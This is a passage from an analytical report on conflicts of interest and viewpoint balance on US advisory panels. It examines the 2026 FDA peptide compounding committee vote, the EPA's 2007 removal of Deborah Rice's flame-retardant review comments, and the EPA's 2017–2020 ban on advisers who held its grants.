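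BPC-157 is the only peptide for which reporters and campaigners described how all the members with industry ties voted. The Daily Herald reported that all the added experts with industry ties voted in favor. Public Citizen's *Stacked FDA Peptide Advisory Committee Delivers for RFK Jr* attributed all eight favorable votes to recently appointed members. If those were the eight members appointed in June, as the matching number suggests, the vote without them would have been 0–6 with one abstention. Removing only seven members with ties would leave it at 1–6 with one abstention.

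The split was much sharper than on the 2005 painkiller panel, where both disputed drugs had some support among members without reported ties. If the FDA had filled the eight seats with other people, BPC-157 would have needed at least seven of them to support it and none to oppose it to win.

The same recalculation isn't possible for the other six peptides, because the published accounts give only some of the individual votes, such as Mohammed's for KPV and semax and Harshbarger's for emideltide. But the June appointees did not always vote together. Eight of them could vote on MOTS-c, which received seven favorable votes, and seven could vote on emideltide, which received six, so each drug lacked the support of at least one appointee.

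As with the painkiller panel, it is hard to tell from the BPC-157 vote whether money influenced anyone. Kennedy's office nominated people who already prescribed or promoted peptides, so their financial interests and prior positions both favored peptides.

### Whether the rules allowed it

The FDA's web page for the meeting listed no waivers, so the agency does not seem to have granted any. If it granted any appearance authorizations, they would not be public. The agenda included a conflict-of-interest statement each morning.

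The most likely explanation for the lack of waivers is the class-matter exemption, which lets committee members take part when a decision affects their employer only as part of a whole industry. The meeting had no sponsor, and adding a peptide to the list would let any qualifying pharmacy use it. If the exemption applied, Mohammed could vote despite being chief medical officer of a clinic chain.

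PBS NewsHour reported that the panel included owners of clinics that sell peptides. The exemption fits them less well, because it covers a stake that comes through an employer, not a member's own investment. The separate exemption for small shareholdings would not normally cover them either, because it applies to publicly traded stock. The FDA may have decided that the vote would not affect the clinics' income directly and predictably enough to count as a conflict. That decision would be easier to defend for a clinic that sold none of the seven peptides than for one that sold several.

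Without the agency's reasoning or the withdrawn 2008 guidance, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the law correctly.

The roster lists several people as barred from particular topics without giving reasons, and some of these restrictions may be recusals. Mohammed could not vote on emideltide or epitalon, but the committee discussed both on Friday morning, so he may have been unavailable then. The restrictions on two academics changed between the FDA's *Draft Meeting Roster* (2026) and the final version. Both academics ended up missing only the last part of the meeting, which also looks more like a scheduling problem than a conflict.

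The conflict rules also did little to address prior positions, such as Alizaidy's online promotion of BPC-157. The main legal safeguard against a one-sided panel was therefore the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement of fair balance.

Most of the panel's votes were close, which HHS could cite as evidence of balance. But most of the opposition came from people who joined only that week, after weeks of bad publicity. Eight of the 11 regular voting members were June appointees. The Act's safeguard against improper influence by the appointing official is probably no easier to enforce than its balance requirement, because a court would struggle to say when choosing like-minded advisers becomes improper.

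The vacancies made this much easier. Because the panel had only three voting members, a single round of appointments could create a majority, and Kennedy did not have to dismiss anyone, unlike the EPA administrators who replaced whole boards. If the FDA had filled the seats as they became empty, eight new members would probably not have joined at once, a month before a vote on a subject Kennedy cared about.

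### The case for the panel

Supporters of the peptides argued that people were already taking them and would get them from the grey market if they couldn't get them from pharmacies. Since 2023, buyers have turned to other sources, including suppliers in China. An executive of Hims & Hers, a telehealth company that lobbied for the change, told the committee that a colleague had sent him a photo of a Queens bodega selling peptides. Mohammed asked whether he would do more harm by voting no and pushing patients toward such sellers.

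Pharmacies do offer some protection, because a patient needs a prescription and the pharmacy must buy its ingredients from a manufacturer that has registered with the FDA and supplies a certificate of analysis. Harshbarger also had a point when he said that the committee's job was to apply the standards for compounding, not those for testing a new drug. Congress created a separate route for compounded drugs that does not require the full approval process.

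It is less clear whether listing would make people safer. Kevin Zacharoff, a pain specialist who opposed emideltide, doubted that the grey market would shrink, because pharmacy versions might cost more. Industry representatives acknowledged that ingredients meeting the legal requirements were not yet available at scale for several of the peptides. These pharmacies don't have to report side effects to the FDA, so the agency might be slow to notice a problem. An FDA official also objected to talk of "restoring" access, since these peptides had never met the conditions in section 503A. Listing could therefore attract new patients as well as existing buyers, and the net effect on safety depends on the number of each.

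The new members could also claim experience that academics lacked: they knew how patients obtained the drugs, what doses they took and what they hoped for. According to Fierce Pharma's *Peptide adcomm Day 2*, Alizaidy saw an "immense" mismatch between real-world data and what the FDA had presented on epitalon. Mohammed complained that the agency's reviewers had relied on superficial searches and ignored hundreds of pages of research. FDA staff replied that they had often asked the nominators for more information without success.

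This kind of experience is useful for judging how a rule would work in practice. It is much weaker evidence that a drug is safe or effective, because a clinic usually has no comparison group and may never hear from patients who did badly and stopped coming. Even Alizaidy, who voted for BPC-157, said he was "frankly disappointed at how incomplete the data was" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026).

A committee that decides what pharmacies may compound should probably include one or two people who prescribe compounded drugs, perhaps ones who don't sell the products under review, but this is not a reason to give prescribers a majority. The FDA could also have invited prescribers to speak without giving them a vote.

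### After the vote

After the votes, the FDA must still propose a rule, take public comments and issue a final version before the list changes. But in a notice filed on October 28, *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances*, HHS (2026) announced that it did not intend to act against licensed pharmacies and doctors who compound certain peptides while the FDA works on the rule.

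*5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that Kennedy signed the notice and that his office, not the FDA, issued it. The policy covers exactly the six peptides the committee had backed. Kennedy might have relaxed enforcement without any vote, but the omission of emideltide suggests that the committee's advice affected which drugs he included. If so, BPC-157 probably would not have been included without the June appointees' votes.

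The notice cites the committee's meetings and data on peptide use as evidence of "significant interest" in compounding the peptides, but it does not claim that they are safe or effective. Pharmacies have to meet certain conditions, and HHS can revisit the policy if a safety or quality problem emerges. The department set no end date, according to *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026), an announcement from NCPA, a pharmacists' association.

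Meanwhile, on September 30, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide drive to recruit more advisers and issued two public notices. One was for scientific and technical experts for every committee with current or expected vacancies, and the other was for consumer representatives. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, said the agency wanted clinicians, researchers and community voices with "fresh perspectives". He had already decided to restore the routine use of advisory committees, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026).

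An open call for nominations should produce a wider choice of candidates than the word of mouth that FDA officials said they relied on in 2008. Filling seats early would also make it harder to remake a committee just before an important vote. But an open call does not limit which candidates officials choose, and their choices were the main problem with the peptide panel.

The compounding committee is due to review five more peptides before February 2027. Unless its membership changes, the June appointees will still hold eight of its 11 regular votes.

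## Excluding an expert for her opinions: the EPA's 2007 flame-retardant panel

The conflict rules did little to keep people with strong opinions off the FDA's peptide panel. The EPA, by contrast, deleted an expert's comments from a panel's report in 2007 after the chemical industry's trade association complained that she had spoken publicly against one of the chemicals under review. The expert, toxicologist Deborah Rice, had chaired the EPA's review of a group of flame retardants. She had no financial stake in the outcome, while scientists with industry funding stayed on other EPA panels.

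### The testimony and the complaint

The panel was reviewing the EPA's draft assessment of four related flame retardants, including decaBDE, which manufacturers used in televisions. The EPA wanted to set a reference dose for each chemical. This is the amount a person could safely swallow every day for life. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, which ran the review for the agency, chose five reviewers and made Rice the chair. She had been a senior risk assessor at the EPA and by then worked for Maine's public health agency, where her job included advising state legislators on a proposed ban on decaBDE.

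The EPA Office of Inspector General's *No Violations Found Regarding Removal of Comments from an External Peer Review* (2009) gives the fullest account of what happened. In October 2006, Rice ticked "No" on a disclosure form that asked whether she had made public statements or taken positions on the chemicals, but noted on the same form that she had written a review of their health effects for the Maine legislature.

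On February 15, 2007, a week before the panel met, Rice testified in favor of the ban. A local newspaper reported that she had no doubt deca should be banned, because it persists in the environment and builds up in the food chain. The next day Oak Ridge emailed the reviewers to check that nothing had changed, "particularly financial changes", and Rice replied that nothing had.

The EPA posted the reviewers' comments in March. In May the American Chemistry Council (ACC), the trade association, sent the newspaper article to George Gray, who ran the EPA's research office. Its letter called Rice "a fervent advocate of banning deca-BDE", according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization. The ACC wanted the EPA to base its final assessment on data and opinions from people other than Rice.

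### The deletion

EPA staff agreed that Rice's statements were a problem but disagreed about why. Some thought the statements created a perception of bias, while others objected only that she had not disclosed them. The staff relied on the newspaper article and never obtained the testimony, though Rice confirmed the substance of the article by phone. They seem to have considered only two options, doing nothing or removing her comments. They could also have kept the comments and added a note about her testimony.

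In August 2007 the EPA replaced the report, without explanation, with a version that left out Rice's name and her comments on all four chemicals. Rice (2008) told a congressional committee, in *Testimony of Deborah Rice, Ph.D*, that the agency had said it would remove only her comments on deca.

That November, after a second letter from the ACC, the EPA added a notice that it had excluded one reviewer's comments "due to the perception of a potential conflict of interest". Gray and a colleague later told the Inspector General that the real problem was her failure to disclose the testimony. The agency gave a third reason in a letter to Congress, a possible lack of impartiality.

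The EPA's best argument was that Rice had not disclosed her testimony. The form asked about public positions, and she had just taken one when she confirmed her answers. A duty to disclose also applies equally to reviewers on either side. But the EPA could have fixed the omission by disclosing the testimony, so deleting her comments made sense only if it objected to her opinion.

It is unclear how much the deletion mattered scientifically. EPA staff found no sign that Rice had influenced the other reviewers, and concluded that removing her comments did not change the panel's main conclusions, partly because the others had made similar ones. But the Environmental Working Group's *EPA Axes Panel Chair at Request of Chemical Industry Lobbyists*, a report by the campaign group that made the case public, compared the two versions and found that at least two of her points had disappeared:

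- The EPA's reference dose relied on a study in which mice received a single dose on one day. To allow for the difference between that and longer exposure, the agency divided the dose by 3 instead of the usual 10. Rice argued that it had not justified this choice. Dividing by 10 would have cut the reference dose by 70 percent.
- People absorb several of these flame retardants at once, and the chemicals seem to harm the brain in similar ways. Rice wanted the EPA to add their risks together.

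Both accounts could be right, since the reviewers may have agreed on the main conclusions but not on every detail. If so, the EPA lost the comments that no other reviewer had made, which were the ones it most needed to answer.

The ACC had asked the EPA not to use the mouse study, but the agency kept it because every reviewer had supported its use. In late 2009 the EPA and several manufacturers agreed to phase out deca. The phase-out supports Rice's view of the chemical but doesn't settle whether she was impartial, because a biased reviewer can still be right.

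### Panelists with industry ties

The Environmental Working Group also looked at seven EPA panels from 2007. It found 17 panelists who worked for makers of the chemicals under review, received industry funding, or had made what the group considered overreaching public statements that the chemicals were safe. One was an ExxonMobil employee on a panel assessing whether ethylene oxide, which ExxonMobil made, could cause cancer.

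In March 2008 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce opened an inquiry. Its chairman, John Dingell, said the EPA had "a backwards way of composing these panels" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Dingell, Stupak Probe EPA Conflict of Interest Rules*, 2008). According to *Why did the EPA fire a respected toxicologist?* (2008), the committee identified eight scientists who had advised EPA panels while receiving chemical industry money to study the chemicals under review. Two scientists worked for companies that made the chemicals or did business with their manufacturers. Dingell also asked the ACC why it had not objected to panelists like these.

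The figure of 17 somewhat overstates the contrast. At least 13 of the 17 made the list because their employers had worked for, or taken money from, companies that made the chemicals, which is a weaker tie than a personal payment. Two other cases are closer to Rice's.

Lorelei Mucci, a Harvard researcher, was on a panel set to review acrylamide, a contaminant in fried and baked food. In August 2007, the month the EPA deleted Rice's comments, Mucci told the media that no amount of acrylamide in food raised the risk of breast cancer. If a firm public statement about a chemical's risks disqualified Rice, it is hard to see why Mucci's did not disqualify her.

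The other case was that of Richard Bull, a consultant who served on the flame-retardant panel with Rice. According to NRDC's *Coalition letter to EPA re PBDE peer review* (2008), the National Academies had asked him in 2004 to resign from a committee on perchlorate, a water pollutant, because he had not disclosed paid work for Lockheed Martin in a lawsuit over perchlorate pollution. The letter was a protest by seven organizations, one of which had given the Academies the evidence against Bull. The lawsuit had nothing to do with flame retardants, so it did not give him a conflict on the EPA's panel. But he had already lost a seat on another panel for not disclosing paid work, and the EPA still kept his comments.

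The Inspector General concluded that the EPA had broken no rules in Rice's case, partly because few rules applied. The panel was not a chartered advisory committee, so the balance requirement in the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not apply. The EPA's peer review handbook was only guidance, and it did not cover complaints that arrived after a panel had met.

### Bias and expertise

The case for excluding people like Rice is that public commitments are hard to reverse. A scientist who has told legislators to get rid of a chemical may find it embarrassing to conclude a week later that people can safely ingest fairly large amounts of it. She may favor the evidence for one side without noticing. Even if she weighs the evidence fairly, the affected companies have reason to doubt that she did, and one purpose of an outside panel is to produce advice that both sides can accept.

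Rice replied that an informed scientific opinion is neither a bias nor a conflict of interest. Otherwise, only people who knew nothing about a chemical could review it. She told Congress that she had no opinion on deca's hazards until the state asked her to study them. This is her best argument, because it distinguishes a conclusion reached by examining evidence from a prior loyalty. But an agency can rarely tell which of the two a newspaper quotation reflects, so it would have to look at how the person reasons.

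Here the EPA could have done so, since Rice had already submitted her comments. She told Congress that she was at first the only reviewer to criticize one feature of the experiments behind the EPA's figures, and that the ACC had made the same criticism. A reviewer determined to condemn deca would have had little reason to criticize the studies that showed it was harmful. According to Rice, the ACC's only evidence of bias in her review was that it disagreed with her about one of deca's health effects.

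She also argued that the two jobs involved different questions, because Maine wanted to know whether safer substitutes existed, while the EPA wanted to determine a safe dose. This argument is only partly convincing because, in the newspaper's account, she also told legislators that deca rapidly breaks down into compounds known to be dangerous, which bears on how much of it is safe.

Another objection is that excluding people for their opinions lets an interested party pick the reviewers. The ACC complained two months after the EPA had published Rice's comments, so it knew what she had written before it asked the agency to disregard them. Excluding people for public statements would also treat experts unequally. Scientists at state health agencies often have to testify in public, while a consultant may give the same kind of opinion to a company in a private report and so look more neutral.

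Complaints from interested parties can still be useful. An environmental group's complaint led Bull to resign from the perchlorate committee, and the undisclosed payments were a good reason to resign. The problem in Rice's case was that the EPA had no clear standard for judging whether the complaint was justified.

### Rules on prior positions

The FDA has a stricter test for removing committee members for bias. Under *Qualifications for members of standing policy and technical advisory committees*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, there must be evidence of bias, and the bias must affect the member's advice. The EPA's case against Rice would probably have failed both parts of this test, because the agency referred only to a perception and had found no fault with her comments.

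In practice, the FDA may exclude people from individual meetings more readily than this. Public Citizen's *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance on Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues*, which seven other groups joined, objected that the agency routinely screened members for "intellectual bias". That phrase does not appear in the draft.

The National Academies had recommended, in their 1992 study of the FDA, asking panel members about their public positions, and thought exclusion "probably warranted" when a finding of bias rested on those positions. They also suggested a compromise in which the excluded expert answers the panel's questions as a witness but does not vote. This would suit a small field like AI sentience, in which almost every expert has published an opinion.

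The EPA's handbook advised against choosing people who had clearly "taken sides", but it also allowed a reviewer to deal with the problem by disclosing any earlier involvement at the start of a meeting. In a second report, *EPA Can Improve Its Process for Establishing Peer Review Panels* (2009), the EPA's Office of Inspector General found that neither the handbook nor the White House's guidance on peer review defined impartiality.

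The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), which was in force when the EPA acted, separates bias from conflict of interest. It ordinarily treats public statements as a potential source of bias, not as a conflict. A biased person may serve on an Academies committee unless they are totally committed to one position and unwilling to consider contrary evidence, and the Academies can also appoint people with different views.

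Distinguishing financial conflicts from bias is useful because they need different kinds of evidence. An agency can establish a financial conflict from a bank statement without judging anyone's character. To find disqualifying bias, it has to decide whether a person would change her mind, and that judgment is much harder to make and easier to abuse. This is a good reason to have a firm rule on financial interests and a more lenient one on opinions.

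Rice's case is a little less clear under this policy than her supporters suggested. A stated position can become a conflict when the person also has a related duty, such as being president of a society that holds the same position. Rice worked for a state agency that favored restricting deca. But she did not run the agency, and her duty was to give legislators her scientific opinion, so she still seems to have had a bias rather than a conflict. In that case, the Academies would have disclosed her position and looked for a reviewer who disagreed with her.

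The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) keeps this approach and makes it more specific. Someone with strong views may serve if new evidence could still change their mind. Members must publicly disclose anything they have published or said in the past five years that takes a position on a central issue. But a financial conflict disqualifies a person unless the Academies can't find a suitable expert without one.

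### How the EPA checked for balance

Balancing opinions requires knowing what they are, and the EPA had struggled with this before. In GAO's *EPA's Science Advisory Board Panels* (2001), auditors examined four panels of the agency's main scientific board. The board's staff aimed for members from the "broad middle" of opinion. For some controversial reviews they scored each candidate from 1 to 10, according to whether the person leaned toward industry, toward environmental groups or toward neither. They then calculated:

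panel score = sum of the members' scores ÷ number of members

A panel with an average score between 4 and 6 counted as balanced, but an average doesn't measure how far apart the members are. Ten people who each score 5 average 5, and so do five people who score 1 and five who score 9. The first panel might miss objections that the second would discuss at length.

The scores also depended on what staff knew about each panelist. Staff placed one panelist in the broad middle based on academic credentials and conduct at earlier meetings. The panelist had reported many consulting fees, including some from a tobacco company, but staff had not asked what the work involved. They kept no records of the scoring, so GAO could not check other cases.

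The staff also did not systematically ask about public positions until a panel's first meeting, when it was too late to choose someone else. Answering was voluntary, and the minutes often left the answers out. At one meeting, the person taking notes left the room while members were making their disclosures. Of the 47 financial disclosure forms that GAO reviewed, the staff had looked at 11 only after the panel's first meeting and had never looked at three. They could not find the forms of eight other panelists.

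One of the four panels reviewed 1,3-butadiene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber. The EPA's draft classified it as a known human carcinogen, but most of the panel preferred "probable". Two members owned stock in companies that made or distributed the chemical. Another had worked on a legal case for a manufacturer and had a leading role in a major industry-funded study. The staff had no record of considering the legal work or the study before the panel met. GAO did not judge whether the panel was balanced, and these ties don't show that the panel was wrong.

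GAO recommended asking candidates about their public positions before appointing them, setting criteria for balance, and considering public comment on proposed panels. The EPA revised the board's procedures, and by 2009 the board was publishing candidates' names for comment. Smaller reviews like Rice's did not include this step. If they had, the ACC could have pointed out her work for Maine before the panel met, and the EPA could have added a reviewer with a different view.

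The EPA left people who might be biased off the smaller panels instead of balancing their opinions with others. The Inspector General explained that it did this because the members did not have to reach a consensus. Including such people and balancing their opinions would make more sense on these panels, because when reviewers write separate comments, one person's bias can't sway a vote and agency staff can judge each comment on its merits.

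The Inspector General made seven recommendations, including internet searches on candidates and a written explanation whenever the EPA accepted or rejected someone with a possible bias. The agency agreed to all seven and set a June 2009 deadline for six of them. It gave no date for the other, which was to define "appearance of a lack of impartiality".

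## The EPA's ban on advisers who held its grants, 2017–2020

On October 31, 2017, EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from all 22 of its advisory committees, saying this would make the committees independent. The ban mainly affected university scientists and left scientists employed by regulated companies eligible. Federal courts ruled against it in 2020 because the EPA had not justified the change, but they did not hold that such a ban would always be unlawful.

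### The directive

Pruitt's one-page directive set out four principles for choosing members. Committees should be independent of the EPA, include more people from state, tribal and local governments, draw on more regions of the country, and rotate their members regularly. Under the first principle, no member could be "currently in receipt of EPA grants" as a project's lead scientist or co-investigator, or benefit substantially and directly from a grant in another position.

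In *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), the EPA announced that members of three committees had received more than $77 million in agency grants over three years while serving. The committees had about 70 seats, so the average was roughly $1.1 million per seat, though the EPA did not say how many members shared the money. The grants paid for research, but a laboratory could easily depend on one of that size.

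The ban had no cooling-off period, so a scientist could join a committee as soon as their grant ended. The text also did not mention members who were applying for a grant, although an applicant arguably has more reason to please the agency than someone who already has the money.

Pruitt exempted state, tribal and local government agencies that received EPA grants. He had a practical reason, since the law requires the EPA's clean air committee to include someone representing state air pollution agencies. But the exemption weakens the argument for the ban. If EPA money makes a professor reluctant to contradict the agency, it could do the same to an official whose department relies on EPA grants.

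The EPA removed one scientist, Robyn Wilson, from its Science Advisory Board because she held an EPA grant. It told another, Rob McConnell, to choose between his EPA-funded research and his seat on an air pollution panel. Some scientists gave up their grants to stay, according to Harvard Law School's Emmett Environmental Law & Policy Clinic, which filed court briefs against the ban on behalf of former federal officials.

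### Why the ban mainly removed academics

University scientists usually have to compete for outside grants to pay for their research, while companies pay for their own scientists' work. A ban on EPA grants therefore affected many academics and almost nobody in industry. It also left the rules on industry funding as they were:

| Scientist | Under the earlier rules | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
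| At a university, with an EPA grant | Could serve, except on matters about the grant | Could not serve on any EPA committee |
| At a state agency, with an EPA grant | Could serve, except on matters about the grant | No change |
| Employed by a regulated company | Could advise on industry-wide matters | No change |
| At a university, with a grant from a regulated company | Could advise on industry-wide matters | No change |

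The class-matter exemption allowed an oil company's toxicologist to help review a national air pollution standard that might cost her employer millions of dollars. The ban excluded a professor with an EPA grant to study lead in drinking water from the same review, although the standard would not affect his grant.

The clinic objected that nothing in the directive justified treating EPA grants differently from industry money. Pruitt's defenders could answer that he was addressing a separate problem, advisers' dependence on the agency, and that other rules already covered industry ties. But those rules are weakest on industry-wide questions, which make up much of the EPA committees' work.

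### Whether the agency's own money is a conflict

The best argument for the ban is that a scientist who depends on EPA grants may hesitate to tell the agency it is wrong, for fear of hurting her next application. Doing so is part of a committee member's job, since the committees review the EPA's research and the science behind its regulations. The fear can affect her advice even if it is unjustified. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's safeguard against improper influence by the appointing official reflects a similar concern.

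Another argument for the ban is consistency. If $20,000 from a drug company could sway an FDA adviser, a much larger EPA grant might also sway an EPA adviser. The concern is strongest for the EPA's Board of Scientific Counselors, which advises on the agency's research programs, because a grantee on that board might be asked to judge the program that pays for her work.

The main reply is that EPA grants do not depend on supporting the agency. Scientists propose their own projects, and other scientists judge the competing proposals. The EPA's *Peer Review Handbook* had concluded that winning such a grant should generally raise no question about a scientist's independence on other projects. A company that dislikes a consultant's advice can stop hiring her, but an EPA official who wanted to punish a grantee would have to get around the peer reviewers. This protection is incomplete because the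 agency still decides which topics to fund.

The EPA's interests are also less predictable than a company's. A drug company almost always wants its drug approved. EPA staff may want to defend a draft assessment, but the agency's leaders may want stricter rules under one president and looser rules under the next, so a grantee who wanted to please the agency would not always know which position to take.

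The EPA's inspector general reported in 2013 that the agency generally did not treat a research grant as a financial conflict, but that a grant could be a concern if the committee planned to discuss the work the grant funded. Federal ethics rules likewise let grantees advise on general questions. Under these rules, a grant was a conflict only when the committee's advice could affect it, and otherwise created at most the appearance of a conflict.

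Pruitt's memorandum explaining the ban offered no evidence that the old approach had failed. In three short paragraphs, he wrote that grants could create "the appearance or reality of potential interference" with members' objectivity, but he cited no grantee who had given biased advice and no study of grantees' advice. Judge David Tatel reprinted the explanation in full in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), the appeals court's opinion on the ban.

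The ban also reduced the expertise available to the EPA's committees. The EPA directs its grants toward new environmental questions, so the recipients often become specialists in the subjects its committees will have to review. The clinic cited a National Academy of Sciences review of one category of EPA grants, which found that half of the grants had produced at least one of the most highly cited publications in its field. Other experts could fill the seats, but on a narrow subject the agency might have few equally good candidates.

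The concern about grants therefore seems real but limited. It is a good reason to keep grantees out of discussions of their own work, and perhaps out of reviews of the program that funds them, but a poor reason to keep them off a panel on an unrelated pollutant. EFSA, by contrast, aims its limits on research funding at money from industry.

Even under a ban on grants, members still depend on the agency more directly, because they could lose their seats for advice the Administrator disliked. The Administrator can remove members at any time before their terms end, and later administrators removed whole boards in 2021 and 2025.

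### The three lawsuits

Scientists, health organizations and environmental groups challenged the ban in federal courts in Washington, Massachusetts and New York. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary and capricious". One way an agency can fail this test is by changing a policy without giving a reasoned explanation. The EPA won the first round in all three courts and lost the second:

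| Court | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | February 12, 2019: dismissed the case, finding the policy lawful and largely a matter for the EPA's discretion | April 21, 2020: an appeals court reversed and found the ban arbitrary and improperly issued |
| Massachusetts | March 27, 2019: dismissed the case as a matter for the EPA's discretion | March 23, 2020: an appeals court held that judges could review the ban and sent the case back |
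| New York | March 21, 2019: dismissed the case for lack of standing | February 10, 2020: found the ban arbitrary in a new case, then struck it down on April 15 |

The most careful legal defense of the ban is in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2019), in which Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed a challenge to it. He described the federal ethics rules as "a floor, not a ceiling". They forbid an agency to use certain people in certain matters, but they don't require it to appoint everyone else. He pointed out that President Obama had told agencies in 2010 not to appoint registered lobbyists to advisory committees, although the ethics rules did not disqualify them.

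McFadden also rejected the argument that the ban would unbalance the committees. Like many judges before him, he held that courts could not review whether a committee was balanced. The challengers' lawyers had conceded that a committee without grantees could still be balanced. He also thought the memorandum explained the new policy well enough, since an agency does not have to prove that a new policy is better than the old one.

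The judge in the first New York case, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Wheeler* (2019), did not rule on any of this, but found that the environmental group NRDC lacked standing, meaning it had not shown the kind of harm that would entitle it to sue. In the Washington case, by contrast, Wilson had lost her seat, and the EPA conceded that the directive was the cause.

NRDC sued again in June 2019 and won before another judge, who held that the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for changing its policy (Cote 2020). According to the Emmett clinic, Cote also faulted the agency for ignoring scientists who had relied on the old policy by accepting both a grant and a committee seat.

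The EPA then asked the court to leave the ban in place while it came up with a better justification. Cote (2020) refused in her April 15 order in *NRDC v. EPA* and struck the ban down, but left Pruitt's other three principles alone. According to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*, the order stopped the EPA from using the policy to exclude grantees in future but did not require it to reopen any existing committee. Scientists who had lost their seats did not automatically get them back.

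### What the appeals court decided

Six days later the appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously against the EPA. President Clinton had appointed two of the judges and President Reagan the third (King 2020, *D.C. Circuit hands down 'resounding win for science'*). Judge Tatel wrote the opinion, which deals with four questions.

The court first had to decide whether judges could review the ban. The EPA argued that the choice of advisers was left to its discretion. Tatel replied that federal regulations require agency heads to check members' interests against the ethics rules, and that this gave judges a standard to apply. The court did not need to rely on the vaguer requirement that panels be balanced.

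The EPA won on the question of whether it could be stricter than the federal ethics rules. Tatel agreed with McFadden that the ban was not unlawful merely because it excluded people whom those rules allowed to serve. The rules let agencies add their own restrictions.

The EPA lost because, as Tatel wrote, it had not adequately explained the directive. It had previously concluded that grantees could give independent advice, but it now assumed the opposite without mentioning the earlier conclusion. It also had not considered whether the ban might exclude the best-qualified scientists, even though several laws require it to base decisions on the best available science.

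At the hearing, the EPA's lawyer tried to avoid this problem by arguing that the ban concerned members' independence from the agency, not conflicts of interest. Tatel found that the argument came too late and would have made no difference, because the EPA had still changed its position on the same people and had to explain why.

The EPA also lost on procedure. An agency that wants to add binding ethics rules must get the Office of Government Ethics to approve them and publish them jointly with the agency. The EPA had skipped this step because it regarded the ban as a statement of its priorities for appointments. Tatel disagreed because the ban was mandatory and excluded people on ethical grounds.

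Opponents of the ban sometimes overstated the ruling's scope. A lawyer for the challengers told King that the court had found the EPA's policy "irrational and illegal". The directive was unlawful as issued, but Tatel wrote that "nothing prevents EPA" from excluding people it used to accept, as long as it explains why. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *DC Circuit Weighs in on EPA's Science Mandates* criticized the ban but more accurately described the decision as procedural.

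The EPA could therefore have issued the ban again, but it would have had to acknowledge its old policy, explain why it no longer trusted grantees to be independent, address the possible loss of expertise and obtain the ethics office's agreement. No court decided whether a ban issued that way would survive. The agency instead chose not to appeal the New York ruling, which left the ban struck down.

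### How the committees changed

By then the ban had been in force for more than two years. GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) compared the committees' membership just before President Trump took office in January 2017 with their membership on March 31, 2018, five months after the directive. The share of academics fell sharply on two of them:

| Committee | Date | Academics | Other members | Academic share |
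|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board | January 2017 | 36 | 11 | 77% |
| Science Advisory Board | March 2018 | 22 | 22 | 50% |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | January 2017 | 11 | 6 | 65% |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | March 2018 | 3 | 12 | 20% |

The number of non-university members doubled on both boards. On the Board of Scientific Counselors, government members rose from three to six and industry members from one to three. A change of president does not usually have this effect. Over the same months after President Obama took office in 2009, the share of academics went from 83 to 82 percent on the first board and from 55 to 56 percent on the second.

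The membership of the Science Advisory Board continued to change. The Emmett clinic cited an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that brought the Massachusetts lawsuit. According to the analysis, university scientists fell from 79 percent of the board in 2017 to 47 percent in 2019. Industry scientists rose from 6 to 22 percent, and consultants, most of them affiliated with industry, rose from 2 to 18 percent.

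These figures do not isolate the effect of the ban, since GAO did not count how many members left because of their grants. Some would have left anyway. The EPA told GAO that five members of the Board of Scientific Counselors had already served six years and could not continue. GAO also found no notable change in 14 of the 18 committees it examined, although it could not check every characteristic for each one.

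The ban also left Pruitt free to replace grantees with academics who had no EPA grants, which would have kept the academic share about the same. The EPA told GAO that it had deliberately reduced the academic share on the Science Advisory Board, because 77 percent was too much for one "stakeholder group" and made the board unbalanced.

That argument depends on universities being an interest group like an industry. Academics often disagree about whether a chemical is dangerous, and a stricter limit on it doesn't usually cost their employers money. They may share some assumptions, though, and a board drawn almost entirely from universities could miss practical knowledge that company or state scientists have. But the Act requires a balance of viewpoints, and a member's employer is a poor guide to their views.

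### GAO's audit of the appointments

GAO also checked whether the EPA had followed its own procedures for appointments from October 2016 through March 2018. Under those procedures, staff compare the nominees and prepare a draft membership grid, which lists the candidates they recommend, their reasons and at least one alternate for each point of view. The Administrator or deputy then makes the final choice. Later readers can use the grid to see whether the agency's leaders followed the staff's advice.

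The EPA prepared grids for 20 of the 22 sets of appointments GAO reviewed. The two exceptions were the 2018 appointments to the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, 20 members in total. The EPA's leaders asked for briefings instead and chose from the full list of nominees rather than a staff shortlist.

The EPA rejected this criticism, arguing that the briefings were more rigorous than the grids and that the Administrator was free to use them. In its formal response, it called the finding "inaccurate and possibly misleading", according to Inside Climate News' *Trump's EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds*. GAO agreed that the Administrator could hold briefings, but noted that the EPA had not supplied any record of them. The briefings may well have been thorough, but without a record, outsiders can't tell whether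 staff recommended the 20 people the agency appointed.

The audit also found gaps in the ordinary checks for conflicts of interest. GAO examined the financial disclosure forms of 74 members whom the EPA had appointed as special government employees:

- On 17 forms, or 23 percent, no ethics official had signed and dated a statement that the member complied with the ethics rules.
- The EPA had received 11 forms more than 30 days after the appointment, which is later than the rules allow. For another 28, the date of receipt was missing.
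- For 42 forms, or 57 percent, GAO could not tell whether an official had reviewed them within the required 60 days.

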